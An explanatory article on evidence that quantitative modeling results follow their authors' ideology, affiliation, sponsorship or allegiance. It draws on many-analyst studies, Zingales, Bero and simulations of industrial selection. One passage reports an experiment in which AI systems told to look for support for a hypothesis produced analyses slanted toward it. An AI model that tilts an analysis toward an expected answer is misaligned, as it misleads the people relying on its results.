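# Evidence that modeling results follow their authors' politics, employers and funders

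## How a modeler's choices shape a result

A quantitative model is a set of equations or rules that turns data and assumptions into a number, such as the cost of a tax cut, the value of a new drug or the amount of oil a country will burn in 2040. Governments and companies use these numbers to decide what to build, buy and permit. Ideally the numbers would depend only on the evidence, but researchers in several fields have reported that they also vary with the modelers' politics, employers or funders. Researchers disagree about how strong this pattern is and what causes it.

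Part of the disagreement comes from how much a model leaves to its author's judgment. Statisticians and economists speak of "researcher degrees of freedom". The broader term "modeler's degrees of freedom" covers the defensible choices of data, parameters, structure and reporting in any model, statistical or not.

### Where the author must choose

Suppose a city council asks a modeler what a proposed tram line would be worth to residents. The modeler first has to settle the question, which is whether "worth" covers only the time that passengers save or also the time that drivers save on emptier roads. The modeler then chooses a comparator, the alternative against which to measure the tram, such as today's slow bus or a better bus service that the city could run instead. The data could be passenger counts from school weeks or from the whole year. The modeler also sets the parameters, the fixed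 numbers in the equations, such as the money value of an hour of a passenger's time. The time horizon, the period over which the model adds up benefits, might be 30 years or 60. The structure is the form of the equations, for example whether ridership grows steadily or levels off. Finally, the modeler decides which result to put in the first line of the summary.

Many parameters are elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by one percent. If a city raises bus fares by 10 percent and passengers make 3 percent fewer trips, the elasticity of trips with respect to the fare is −0.3. Revenue then rises by nearly 7 percent (1.10 × 0.97 ≈ 1.07). If the elasticity is −1.2, trips fall by 12 percent and revenue drops by about 3 percent. The value a forecaster takes from the published literature can therefore determine whether the forecast shows revenue rising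 or falling.

### How small choices compound

Suppose a modeler with no leaning would value the tram at 100 million. Two colleagues each make five of the choices differently. One leans toward the tram, and each of her five choices raises the total by 15 percent. The other leans against it, and each of his divides the total by 1.15.

| Choice | Leaning toward the tram | Leaning against | Her total (millions) | His total (millions) |
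|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Counts drivers' time too | Counts passengers only | 115 | 87 |
| Comparator | Today's bus | An improved bus | 132 | 76 |
| Data | School weeks | Whole year | 152 | 66 |
| Parameter | Higher value of an hour | Lower value of an hour | 175 | 57 |
| Time horizon | 60 years | 30 years | 201 | 50 |

Her total is about twice the neutral figure, because 1.15 to the fifth power is 2.01. His is about half the neutral figure, so her total is about four times his. A reviewer who checks either model row by row will find nothing to object to, since a competent person could defend every entry.

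The gap in this example comes more from the choices leaning the same way than from the size of each one. If a modeler settled each of the five choices by tossing a coin, 20 of the 32 possible outcomes would land within 15 percent of the neutral figure, because the choices would mostly cancel. All five would point the same way in only 2 of the 32. A slight but consistent tilt can therefore produce a gap that carelessness rarely would. The example assumes that the effects of the choices multiply and that no single choice dominates, but in real models one often does.

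### How far choices move real results

The social cost of carbon is the damage, in dollars, that one more ton of carbon dioxide causes. Economists estimate it with integrated assessment models, which join a simple model of the climate to a model of the economy. Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, compared William Nordhaus's estimate of $11 per ton with the more than $200 implied by Nicholas Stern's review for the British government. He traced most of the gap to the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which an analyst marks down future costs and benefits. At 5 percent a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts for 76 cents today, and at 1 percent it counts for $37. Economists who prefer a high rate point to the returns people earn in financial markets, while those who prefer a low one argue that later generations should not count for less. A US government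 working group chose 3 percent, a middle figure that its members "could all live with", in Pindyck's words, and arrived at an estimate of about $33.

Pindyck concludes that such a model lets a modeler obtain "almost any result one desires", but he does not show that Nordhaus or Stern started from a preferred policy and worked backward. The arguments for both discount rates are older than either estimate. Pindyck thinks the models are useful for teaching students how emissions, temperature and income connect, but that problems start when people read them as forecasts. The review *Computational modelling for decision-making* warns more generally that people who confuse one purpose of a model with another may misjudge how far to rely on it.

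Choices about data can matter just as much. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, estimates the length of the tasks that an AI model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take humans. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), this length doubles every 196 days if the trend line starts in 2019, every 131 days if it starts in 2023 and every 89 days if it starts in 2024. Over two years, the slowest rate would multiply the length by about 13 and the fastest by nearly 300. An analyst might reasonably start in 2024 because they think progress sped up then, or start earlier because they distrust short series.

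The choice of headline figure also matters. For Claude Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic released in early 2026, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes at 50 percent success. Without the publicly available tasks, it falls to 7 hours 11 minutes. Reasonable alternatives to METR's curve change the 50 percent figure by a factor of about 1.5, usually downward, and the 80 percent figure by a factor of about 2, usually upward. An analyst could thus report the same change of method as bad or good news for AI progress, depending on the success rate in the headline. Most of these variations fall within METR's published margins of error, which are often a factor of two in each direction.

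A model's structure has its largest effect on forecasts, because there is no data yet to rule out a shape. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis of the same measurements, compared four curves for the growth of AI ability and found that they fitted the record up to December 2025 about equally well. Three of the curves eventually pass any task length, while the fourth levels off and almost never reaches tasks of one month. A commenter objected that the record goes back to 2019 and that some of the curves looked unlikely to fit the early years. The author refitted the curves to the whole record and reported much the same result.

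The standard remedy is sensitivity analysis: modelers change their assumptions, one by one or together, and report how much the result changes. This matters more in bigger models because errors in uncertain inputs accumulate, which specialists call the uncertainty cascade, according to the teaching guide *Sensitivity Analysis*. The econometrician Edward Leamer urged his colleagues to use sensitivity analysis decades ago. *What can mathematical modelling contribute to a sociology of quantification?* recounts that he later said they were reluctant because such tests can expose how fragile the evidence is.

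### What happens when many analysts get the same data

Changing the assumptions can change a result a great deal, as in the cases above. Since the 2010s, researchers have also studied how much competent people differ when they make their own choices, by giving many teams the same dataset and question. In an early and well-known example, 29 teams examined whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found statistically significant evidence that they do, and nine did not.

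Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) and a large group of collaborators report the broadest test so far in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*. They had at least five independent analysts rework one claim from each of 100 published studies, for 504 reanalyses in all. Only 34 percent of the new estimates fell within 0.05 standard deviations of the original. The conclusions held up better, with 74 percent of reanalyses supporting the original claim, 24 percent finding no effect or an unclear one, and 2 percent finding the opposite.

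*The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein, Pörtner and colleagues, 2025) examines which research choices make estimates differ. In the study, 146 teams estimated how a US program that lets some immigrants who arrived as children live and work legally affected full-time employment. Each team did the task three times, with less freedom each time. With full freedom, the middle half of the estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points, and teams defined the comparison group of unaffected people in very different ways. When the organizers prescribed the research design, the span rose to 4.0 points, partly because some teams did not follow the instructions. When they also supplied cleaned data, it fell to 2.4. This suggests that differences in data cleaning, which readers of a finished paper rarely see, contribute to the variation, although the fall in overall variation was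 not statistically significant. The problem is also easy to exaggerate, since most teams' estimates were fairly close together even with full freedom and a minority of teams produced the extreme ones.

None of this involves a motive. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) added one artificially, in about 5,000 analyses run by AI systems instead of human teams. Systems given the same dataset tested the same hypothesis and estimated the same quantity, but some were told that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible, and others were told to look for analyses that would support it. Telling a system what to expect shifted its conclusions only modestly. The share of analyses backing the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, among systems most strongly told to find support than among those told that the hypothesis was implausible.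 A gap remained among analyses that an automated auditor had judged valid. The experiment shows how far analytical choices can move a result. It is weak evidence of how often scientists make those choices to get the result they want, because software following an instruction is a poor stand-in for a person with a salary and a reputation.

### Four ties between authors and results

Authors can have a stake in a result through their ideology, affiliation, sponsorship or allegiance. Ideology means the author's political convictions, such as a belief that taxes are too high. Affiliation is the institution that employs the author, such as a university, ministry, bank or drug company. Sponsorship is the funding for a particular study, so a university professor can have an industry sponsor for one paper and a public one for the next. Researcher allegiance is a researcher's belief in, training in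 or authorship of the treatment being tested, as when a psychologist runs a trial of a therapy she devised. One author can have several of these ties, which makes it hard to tell which of them matters.

Results track authors when estimates across many studies differ on average according to their authors' politics, employers or funders. If fifty company-funded studies of a drug find an average benefit of 30 percent and fifty independent ones find 20 percent, the true benefit may be 20 percent, 30 percent or some other figure. The gap alone doesn't show which is right. It also doesn't show that a given company-funded study is wrong, because the two groups will overlap and some independent studies will report more than 30 percent. Similarly, the reanalysts in a study by Aczel and colleagues found smaller effects on average than the original authors had (0.49 standard deviations against 0.73).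 Aczel and colleagues note that the original estimates may have been too high, the reanalyses too low, or both.

When modeling results follow their authors' politics, employers or funders, four explanations are possible. Influence means that an author's interest or conviction changes the reported result. Selection means that sponsors, employers and researchers choose each other, or choose projects, so that results line up without anyone changing them. Honest disagreement means that groups reach different results in good faith because they start from different evidence, methods or mandates. Weak statistics means that the pattern itself is doubtful because it rests on small samples, errors or fragile analysis.

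More than one can be true at once, but they lead to different expectations on four questions:

- Does the association exist? If weak statistics is the right explanation, it should fade under careful checking. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reported that teams favoring immigration found it better for public support of social programs than teams opposed to it did, and that five design decisions accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, traced the association to a coding error that had in effect dropped 80 data points from four teams. With the error corrected, it was no longer statistically significant. An earlier analysis of the same experiment had left 95.2 percent of the variation between estimates unexplained, as *ForkSCOPE*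 (2026) notes.
- Does it survive when both sides model the same object? If companies only pay for studies of their most promising drugs, the gap should shrink once both groups study the same drug. Influence predicts that it will persist, and so does honest disagreement over methods.
- Do interested forecasts turn out wrong in the interested direction? Influence predicts that they will. Honest disagreement gives no reason to expect errors on that side in particular, though selection can produce them if a sponsor picks the most optimistic forecaster available.
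- Do results change when the incentive changes? If the same forecaster gives a different answer after a change of paymaster, with the evidence unchanged, neither selection nor honest disagreement explains it easily.

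## The case that interests and convictions bend results

Economists' theory of regulatory capture tries to explain why government regulators often end up serving the companies they oversee. In *Preventing Economists' Capture*, Luigi Zingales (2014), a finance professor at the University of Chicago, applied it to his own profession. He points out that regulators need information that only the industry holds, and that their best job prospects outside government are usually in the industry too. He thinks economists are in much the same position, because they compete for companies' private data, and consulting work and board seats tend to go to people whose views companies like. Even if nobody takes a bribe or sets out to please business, researchers whose work happens to please it will become more popular and successful than the rest.

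Zingales does not think capture is complete. Economists who work from public data have less reason to please a company. Those who write for a wide audience may be tempted to criticize business instead, because the public has a large appetite for such criticism.

Lisa Bero, who studies research integrity at the University of Colorado, makes a similar case about drug, tobacco and food companies. *Influences on evidence* (Bero 2018) cites a review which found that studies sponsored by a drug's maker were about 30 percent more likely than others to find the drug effective. Both groups of studies used similar methods, such as randomization, so Bero looks for the cause in how sponsors frame the question and which results they report.

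### Papers on executive pay

Zingales tested his argument on research about executive pay, a topic he chose because economists disagree about it. Some think competition for talent sets pay, and others think weak boards let executives overpay themselves.

Luigi Zingales took the 150 most downloaded papers on executive pay in a large online archive, dropped a few surveys and sorted the remaining 144 by the conclusions in their abstracts. About 15 percent concluded that pay levels were justified or too low, 21 percent that they were too high, and the rest were neutral. Among papers with at least one business school author, 19 percent defended pay levels and 16 percent criticized them. Among papers with no such author, 8 percent defended them and 28 percent criticized them. Papers in the sample had 83 citations on average, and those that defended pay levels had about 78 more than other papers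 with the same number of downloads.

The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. Zingales reports that three leading economics journals leaned toward defending executives, but only three of the 144 papers had appeared in them, and two of those produced the result. The business school gaps were marginally significant. The law professor Lucian Bebchuk, a critic of executive pay, had co-written ten of the papers, and once Zingales accounted for them, the gap in criticism fell from 12 percentage points to 7 and was no longer significant. Zingales also sorted the abstracts himself with his hypothesis already in mind, so his judgments were open to the kind of bias he describes.

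Zingales also uses a survey of prominent economists, in which those who had served on a corporate board were four times as likely as the others to disagree that the typical chief executive earns more than he or she contributes to the company. Board members may know more about the subject, but they did not claim more confidence in their answers. Companies may also choose board members who already hold friendly views. Zingales accepts that possibility, and says of the business school result that "selection or actual distortion does not matter a great deal", because industry gets a sympathetic faculty either way. That is reasonable if the concern is the balance of published opinion, but the difference matters a lot to a reader judging whether a particular estimate is too high.

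### From the question to the parameters

A sponsor can shape a body of research before anyone collects data. In a sample of 213 nutrition trials that Bero describes, two-thirds of the food industry's studies tested specific nutrients, which companies can add to products and advertise. Other trials more often looked at whole foods and diets. Coca-Cola paid for research on the benefits of exercise rather than the harms of sugar. Tobacco companies set up a research center that published studies on carpet fumes and office plants, then used those studies to suggest that other substances mattered more than secondhand smoke. Even if each of these studies is accurate, together they leave readers of the literature with a distorted picture of what is harmful.

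Researchers next choose what to compare a product with. Suppose a new drug helps 50 patients in 100, an older drug helps 48 and a sugar pill helps 30. A trial against the sugar pill shows a large benefit and a trial against the older drug shows almost none, and both are correct. In *Uncovering Hidden Bias in Clinical Research*, a podcast interview from Issues in Science and Technology, Bero recalls that her first work on bias examined collections of articles that drug companies paid journals to publish. A collection on new treatments for anxiety might cover a single drug and never compare it with another.

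The choice of parameters and thresholds can also bend results, as in the cost-effectiveness models that drug companies submit to health services. According to Bero's talk in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), the tobacco industry promoted standards under which a study would need to find a larger effect to show harm than to show benefit. Such a standard could dismiss a small increase in risk that harms many people. For example, if 100 million people breathe secondhand smoke, and it raises their risk of a disease from 1 percent to 1.25 percent, it causes 250,000 extra cases.

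Zingales cites a 2002 paper that three economists wrote for the mortgage company Fannie Mae. Using historical data, they estimated that the chance of a shock as severe as the one its capital rules assumed was less than 1 in 500,000. Six years later, the US government had to take over Fannie Mae. The episode does not show that the fee changed the answer, because an unpaid analyst with the same data might have produced the same figure. But the estimate depended heavily on treating the past as a guide.

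### Stopping when the answer looks right

Researchers can bend a result through their choice of when to stop analyzing, even if no single choice is bad. Suppose a modeler expects a positive effect, but the true effect is zero and each analysis is equally likely to come out positive or negative. When an analysis comes out negative, she suspects a mistake, finds a questionable choice in the data and tries again. When one comes out positive, it looks right to her and she stops. She is willing to try up to four times.

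All four analyses will be negative in only 1 case out of 16 (½ × ½ × ½ × ½), so she will report a positive effect 94 percent of the time. With two analyses the figure would be 75 percent, and with three, 88 percent. She would hardly feel that she had been searching, because she would run only one analysis half the time and fewer than two on average. A colleague who expected a negative effect and worked through the same four analyses in the same order would report the opposite sign in 14 cases out of 16.

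Neither of them has been dishonest. Checking a surprising result for errors is good practice. The problem is that they check welcome results less carefully.

The 94 percent figure assumes that the four analyses are independent. Analyses of a single dataset usually share most of their information, so their results tend to agree, and the true figure would fall between 50 and 94 percent. The example also counts only the sign of the effect. A statistically significant effect in the favored direction is less likely to occur by chance, with a probability that rises from 2.5 percent for one analysis to about 10 percent for four independent ones.

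Borjas and Breznau describe a similar pattern among teams studying immigration and support for social programs. Every team first reproduced a published finding of no effect, and teams with strong views then seemed to extend the analysis in ways that moved the estimate toward their own position. The evidence for this became much weaker when Auspurg and Brüderl corrected the coding error in the data.

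### Withheld results and review by management

A sponsor may still control whether anyone sees a finished study. Bero and her colleagues examined 20 trials in which the makers of gabapentin tested the drug for unapproved uses. Internal company documents, made public through litigation, contained directions to publish trials with positive results and not those with negative ones. Only 12 of the 20 trials were published, and in 8 of those the main outcome in the article differed from the one in the trial's original plan.

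Bero's team also compared what companies had reported to the US drug regulator about 33 new drugs with the later journal articles. The articles left out 41 main outcomes, none of them favorable to the drug, and included 15 that the regulator had never received, all of them favorable. This is some of the strongest evidence for influence, because both versions describe the same trials. It is hard to explain why the omissions ran in one direction by companies choosing sympathetic researchers or by honest disagreement over methods.

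Zingales compares the problem to a person who flips a coin many times and may report only the tails. A reader who knows the number of flips can work out the number of heads. Without it, an unbroken run of tails looks like an established fact. He therefore wants researchers who use a company's data to disclose how many related studies they ran but did not publish.

Companies can also ask to see a paper before publication. Harvard Business School's case studies often rely on a company's private information, and the company must approve the case before its release. Zingales quotes a professor there who had written a case on Enron, the energy company, from public sources. After Enron complained, a member of the school's administration suggested that he consider teaching a colleague's case, which was written with the company's cooperation. He eventually withdrew his own.

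The pressure can also work without anyone asking for a particular result. A colleague of Zingales had written favorably about payday loans, and a lender then invited her to run a study with it. The lender had no say over her conclusions, but an embarrassing result would have put future cooperation in doubt. "Nobody is doing anything improper", Zingales writes, but published studies will still tend to show such loans in a good light. Staff economists face more direct pressure when their employer reviews their papers before release, as some central banks do.

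Readers often can't tell how much control a sponsor had. Bero told the National Academies about interviews with lead academic investigators on industry-funded drug trials whose articles said the sponsor had no role in design or conduct. Of them, 92 percent said the sponsor had been involved in the design, and 73 percent said the same of the data analysis. Only a third of 80 authors said they had the final say over the article. Bero (2019), in *When big companies fund academic research*, urges scientists never to sign an agreement that lets a funder block publication.

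Readers seem to discount research when they learn of such arrangements. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2025) estimates that people value an economics paper with a conflict of interest at 61 percent of one without. According to Chicago Booth's *Conflicts of Interest Erode Trust in Research*, trust in a paper's conclusions fell by about half when the company that supplied the data had a right to review the results, and rose by 12 percent when the company had waived that right. These figures measure readers' suspicion and can't show how far the results actually moved.

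### Reviewers who prefer welcome conclusions

Other researchers decide what gets published, and they have convictions too. Several experiments have tested whether those convictions affect reviews by giving reviewers the same manuscript with different conclusions.

Abramowitz and colleagues (1975) sent reviewers a short report on the psychological well-being of student political activists and nonactivists. The report had two versions, with the mentions of activists and nonactivists swapped in the results and discussion. The reviewers, some more liberal than others, believed they were helping to test a form for evaluating manuscripts. According to Borjas and Breznau, left-leaning psychologists gave a higher rating to the version in which the activists were healthier. The bias appeared in some of the recommendations on whether to publish, but reviewers' politics made little difference to their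 ratings on specific criteria of scientific quality.

*Ideologiske skjevheter i (trygde)forskningen?*, a talk by Finseraas on ideological bias in social research, describes an experiment in which he, Midtbøen and Thorbjørnsrud asked Norwegian social scientists to assess two invented studies. One was a randomized trial of meetings between ethnic Norwegians and newly arrived refugees. Social scientists who read that the meetings had made participants' attitudes less liberal rated the trial as worse and less important than those who read that the meetings had made them more liberal. The other study was about robots in care for the elderly, a subject with little political charge, and its conclusion made no difference to the ratings.

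The effect also appears outside politics. In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) gave 75 psychology journal reviewers a manuscript whose results either supported or contradicted the dominant view in their field. Reviewers were more likely to reject the contradictory version, and they rated its methods as poorer even though both versions used the same ones.

One possible defense of the reviewers is that someone who knows of many sound studies pointing one way has some reason to suspect an error in a study that points the other way. Finseraas treats the conclusion as irrelevant to the quality of the research. That is right for the study's design but less clearly right for how much to believe its result. The defense is weaker against the findings of Abramowitz and colleagues, because the verdict in that study varied with the reviewer's politics as well as with the result.

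These experiments all test how people judge other people's work, so they don't show that the same people would bend their own estimates. Zingales connects the two by arguing that researchers who expect an editor to dislike a conclusion will soften it before they submit the paper, without being asked. Because economics journals don't let authors submit a paper to several journals at once, a rejection after a long review sets them back, particularly if they don't have a permanent post.

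### Why good faith offers little protection

People who hold this view mostly do not accuse researchers of lying. Zingales calls most academic economists "very honest people", and Bero says the trouble does not come from "bad apples". They argue that each of these routes works through decisions that feel reasonable at the time, so a researcher's clear conscience is weak evidence that the result was not influenced. Bero quotes medical researchers who are sure they are immune. One said, "My colleagues are influenced, but I'm not." Another reasoned that ties to every company protected him from influence by any of them.

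Bero also doubts that disclosure solves the problem. Disclosure lets readers detect a sponsor effect, the difference between sponsored and unsponsored results, but does not remove it. She cites experiments in which advisers who disclosed a financial interest then gave more biased advice.

People who hold this view disagree about whether political convictions are as dangerous as money. Bero thinks they are less dangerous, because companies in an industry all want the same answer and their money pushes many researchers in one direction, while personal beliefs vary and good academics often change their minds. Honeycutt and Jussim (2020) take the opposite view of the social sciences in *A Model of Political Bias in Social Science Research*. They think political loyalties distort research and that "extreme ideological homogeneity" makes the distortion worse. Bero's argument depends on convictions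 being varied enough to cancel out. That may not be true, at least in Norway, where Finseraas reports that 82 percent of social scientists support one of four left-leaning parties, compared with 44 percent of voters.

### What the view predicts

If interests and convictions bend results, the answer to each of the four questions that separate the explanations should be yes. When both sides model the same object, the part of the gap that comes from choosing different questions would disappear, and Bero suspects that this part is large in drug trials. Differences in comparators, parameters and reporting could still produce a large gap. Borjas and Breznau warn that testing for this remaining gap by comparing only teams that use the same method will hide any effect that ideology has through the choice of method.

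If interests bend results, promoters of a new railway would tend to underestimate its cost. Zingales observes that the pressure to please editors and deans largely ends with tenure. If so, professors' findings should become less friendly to business afterward, but he doesn't test this.

Zingales cites one historical case as a sign that independent data weakens capture. The theory that share prices already reflect the available information goes against the interests of people who pick shares for a living. It emerged at about the time that the University of Chicago gave all researchers access to a database of share prices. The timing is only suggestive, and Zingales acknowledges in a footnote that the center behind the database funds his research.

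## The case for selection and honest disagreement

Scientists who work in industry often resent the suspicion that their results depend on who pays them. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) quote three who point out that researchers in industry, government and universities come from the same schools and often the same laboratories, and who call distrust of company scientists "completely irrational". Holman and Bruner think such people can be right about their own integrity, but argue that a sponsor can bias a whole field without changing anyone's mind, by paying for more work from researchers whose methods already suit the sponsor.

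### Choosing researchers instead of changing them

Their main case is a class of heart drugs. Most heart attacks follow an irregular heartbeat, so in the 1970s some cardiologists hoped that drugs to suppress it would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could make the condition worse, and his group judged them by whether patients survived. Others, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, judged them by whether the irregular beats became rarer, which took days or weeks instead of years and cost far less.

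Drug companies mostly funded the researchers who counted heartbeats. They also arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US drug regulator should evaluate the drugs, where one speaker called it "unreasonably expensive" to measure deaths. During the 1980s counting heartbeats, the quicker method, became the field's default, even among researchers without industry money. In 1989 a large randomized trial showed that the drugs sharply raised the risk of death. Estimates of the number of people the drugs killed range from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands.

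Holman and Bruner stress that Morganroth recommended much the same methods before and after he began working with the companies, and they argue that the companies hired him for his views. Several industry-funded researchers even helped lead the trial that exposed the drugs' danger. But funding could still influence a researcher whose views stay the same, because without the money he might have changed his mind as warnings accumulated. Winkle did change his mind, and companies canceled his contracts after he found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more strictly. Other researchers could see that they might lose funding for doing the same, so selection can itself give researchers a reason to keep to the views companies favor.

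To rule out unconscious influence, Holman and Bruner simulated a community in which money cannot affect anyone's judgment. Twenty scientists choose between a treatment that works 50 percent of the time and the sponsor's drug, which works 45 percent of the time. Each scientist has her own method of measuring success, which makes each treatment look somewhat better or worse than it is. In every round she tests the treatment she thinks is better, then revises her belief based on her own and her colleagues' results. She does this using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Now and then a scientist leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone already there, most often someone who runs many trials.

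In this simulation, the sponsor only paid for extra trials by scientists whose method made its drug look better than it is by more than a set margin. Even small amounts of funding made the community less likely to settle on the better treatment, because the sponsored scientists supplied more of the evidence and trained more of the newcomers. When everyone used the same method, the sponsor had nobody to select and its money had no such effect. Adding a public funder that rewarded the most productive scientists made matters worse, because the sponsor's money had already made the scientists it funded more productive. A public funder that ignored company-funded trials when judging productivity improved matters.

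Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that the sponsor in the earlier simulation knows in advance how each scientist's method will perform, which no real company could. They built a version with 100 scientists in which the sponsor learns by trial and error whom to fund. They expected selection to fail without the advance knowledge, but it still worked, and funding scientists at random partly counteracted it. However, their sponsor can fund as many scientists as it likes, which makes selection easier. Both simulations show that selection could bias a field, but not how often it has.

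Rules about methods could limit selection. Beyermann argues in *Bending pharmaceutical science* that regulations on which drugs may be sold limit it by reducing the variety of methods. This remedy may be risky, though. With the heart drugs, a rule that made the quicker method the standard would have locked in the mistake.

### A worked example

Suppose 20 laboratories study whether a drug changes patients' scores on a symptom scale, where a positive change means improvement. Ten measure patients after a month and find an average change of +2. The other ten measure them after a year and find an average change of −2. Each laboratory publishes one study, so the average across the published studies is 0.

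The drug's maker then funds the first ten, which lets them publish three studies each. The literature now has 30 studies averaging +2 and 10 averaging −2, so its mean is (30 × 2 − 10 × 2) ÷ 40 = +1, even though nobody has changed or hidden a result.

The effect grows if new laboratories copy methods in proportion to the number of studies published using each one. Three-quarters of them will then measure after a month. If the company keeps tripling the output of these laboratories, 90 percent of new studies will use that method, and the mean of all new studies will be +1.6. A review of 4,000 such studies would give the same wrong impression as a review of 40, with a smaller margin of error.

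Someone comparing sponsored with unsponsored studies would find a gap of 4 points and might suspect the company of pressuring researchers. Following a single laboratory would weaken that suspicion, because it found +2 both before and after it received the money. Averaging each method separately would also help explain the gap, because the reader would see +2 for one method and −2 for the other and look for the reason.

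The original mean of 0 may also have been wrong. If patients care most about how they feel after a year, the right answer is −2 and the funding moved the literature further from it, but if they care most about the first month, the funding moved the literature closer to the right answer.

### Misleading people with accurate results

A company may not need to fund research if some studies by other people already suit it. In 1954 the US tobacco industry sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasized favorable research on smoking. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) call this tactic selective sharing in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*.

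Selection works because small studies often give the wrong answer by chance. Suppose an old treatment helps 50 percent of patients and a new one helps 55 percent. The new treatment will help fewer than half the patients, and so look worse than the old one, in about 26 percent of 10-patient studies. That falls to about 13 percent with 100 patients and less than 0.1 percent with 1,000. If 20 laboratories each run a 10-patient study, someone who wants to discredit the new treatment can expect about five genuine results to pass on.

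Weatherall and colleagues simulated this with policy makers who started out skeptical of the new treatment. The policy makers heard from some of the scientists directly and from a propagandist who forwarded only the unfavorable results. In many runs the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite. Policy makers did better when the studies were larger, when the difference between the treatments was greater or when they listened to more scientists. Adding scientists to the field often made the policy makers' beliefs less accurate if they still listened to the same number, because more studies came out unfavorable by chance and the propagandist could forward them.

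The policy makers in the simulation take the propagandist's evidence at face value. Real ones can be more suspicious, and Weatherall and colleagues suggest allowing for the chance that someone has filtered the evidence. People can also filter evidence without meaning harm. When a journalist who always reported one result for each side took the propagandist's place in the simulation, policy makers still moved toward the truth, but often much more slowly than if the journalist had picked two results at random.

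Accurate research on a different question can also mislead. Coca-Cola, for example, supported studies of exercise. In *Industrial Distraction*, O'Connor and Freeborn (2025) explain how such research can mislead even perfectly rational people. Someone who starts sneezing may reasonably suspect a cold. If she then learns the pollen count is high, she should think a cold less likely, because pollen already explains the sneezing. In the same way, good evidence that inactivity causes obesity gives people a reason to blame sugary drinks less. In the mid-20th century, the sugar industry funded research on fat and heart disease, while egg and dairy groups funded research on sugar. O'Connor and Freeborn cite historians who found little evidence that the sugar industry's money changed the nutrition research itself.

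An inquiry that clears every researcher of influence therefore does not clear the literature of bias.

### Why honest researchers can disagree

Even without selection by a sponsor, researchers may reach different results because they have seen different evidence. Suppose two economists forecast what will happen if a city raises bus fares by 10 percent. One has found an elasticity of −0.3 in cities where few households own cars, and the other has found −1.2 in cities where most do. Both then read a study that reports −0.6, and each gives it as much weight as her own experience. The first moves to −0.45 and forecasts about 5 percent more revenue, while the second moves to −0.9 and forecasts almost no change.

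Their methods will differ too. The second economist will want several years of data, because people take time to buy a car and give up the bus, while the first has no such reason to wait. Neither is careless, and each would be ignoring what she knows if she adopted the other's method without an argument for it.

If they agree on how to read new evidence, the gap between them should shrink as evidence accumulates. After nine studies like the first, they would be at −0.57 and −0.66. But some disagreements would survive any amount of data. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* points out that researchers can judge the same evidence by different, equally legitimate standards. For example, one may care most about avoiding a false alarm, and another about not missing a real harm.

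A field also benefits from such differences. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, note that scientists who all run the same tests could miss what other tests would reveal. But the same variety of methods gives a sponsor something to select from.

An account based on honest disagreement must also explain why results line up with interests instead of scattering at random. One possibility is that people inside an industry know more about it. Rolin (2019), in *The Epistemic Significance of Diversity*, lists access to different evidence as one way members of a research community can differ. A drug company has watched its product through years of testing, and a railway's engineers know the ground they will build on. If insiders are more optimistic than outsiders, they may be right.

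The oil company Exxon's record offers some support for trusting insider knowledge. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) reports that Exxon's scientists made remarkably accurate predictions of carbon emissions and global warming in the late 1970s, but that the company did not disclose them. Insider knowledge is therefore a better reason to trust what a company believes in private than what it chooses to publish.

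Researchers' political convictions may be a result of their findings rather than a cause. An economist who concludes from the evidence that high taxes strongly discourage work has a good reason to favor lower taxes. Her politics will then match her estimates because the estimates shaped her politics. A survey that records both at the same time cannot show which came first.

Results can also follow employers because institutions have different mandates. Suppose a tax cut that costs 100 billion a year will expire in two years. A budget office that must assume current law stays in place will put the ten-year cost at 200 billion, while a bank that expects the legislature to renew the tax cut will put it at 1,000 billion. The two may still agree about what is likely to happen, since the budget office is estimating the cost under current law and the bank is forecasting what the legislature will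 do.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook, used a lenient threshold for statistical significance when they reported benefits to users' well-being. Studies of possible harm around the 2020 US election, on which Meta worked with outside researchers, used a stricter one. Leaving Facebook was associated with a 2.6 percent fall in votes for Donald Trump, which was not significant under the stricter threshold but would have been under the lenient one. A stricter threshold makes statistical sense when a study tests many outcomes, and different teams wrote the papers. Honest disagreement can explain each threshold on its own, but it explains less convincingly why the lenient one was used for the favorable results.

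### Doubts about the association itself

Some skeptics question whether modeling results follow politics at all. Their best example is the immigration experiment, where the link with politics faded after a coding error was corrected. Some tests have also found no link between economists' politics and their results.

Studies of how authors' interests affect results also depend on modeling choices, including who counts as having an interest. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in leading journals. An author worked for industry in 8 percent of them, and some tie was evident from the article itself in 20 percent. Searching public records for recent funding, employment or joint work with any of four technology companies raised the share with ties to 49 percent, and including editors and reviewers raised it to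 an estimated 80 percent. Most of these articles could therefore count as either "tied" or "independent," depending on the definition.

The broad definition is well justified because fewer than half of the articles with ties disclosed them. But it counts an article as tied if even one author wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee in the past few years, which is a weak reason to expect a slanted result. An analyst could choose the definition that gave the largest or smallest gap, depending on whether they wanted to find influence or deny it.

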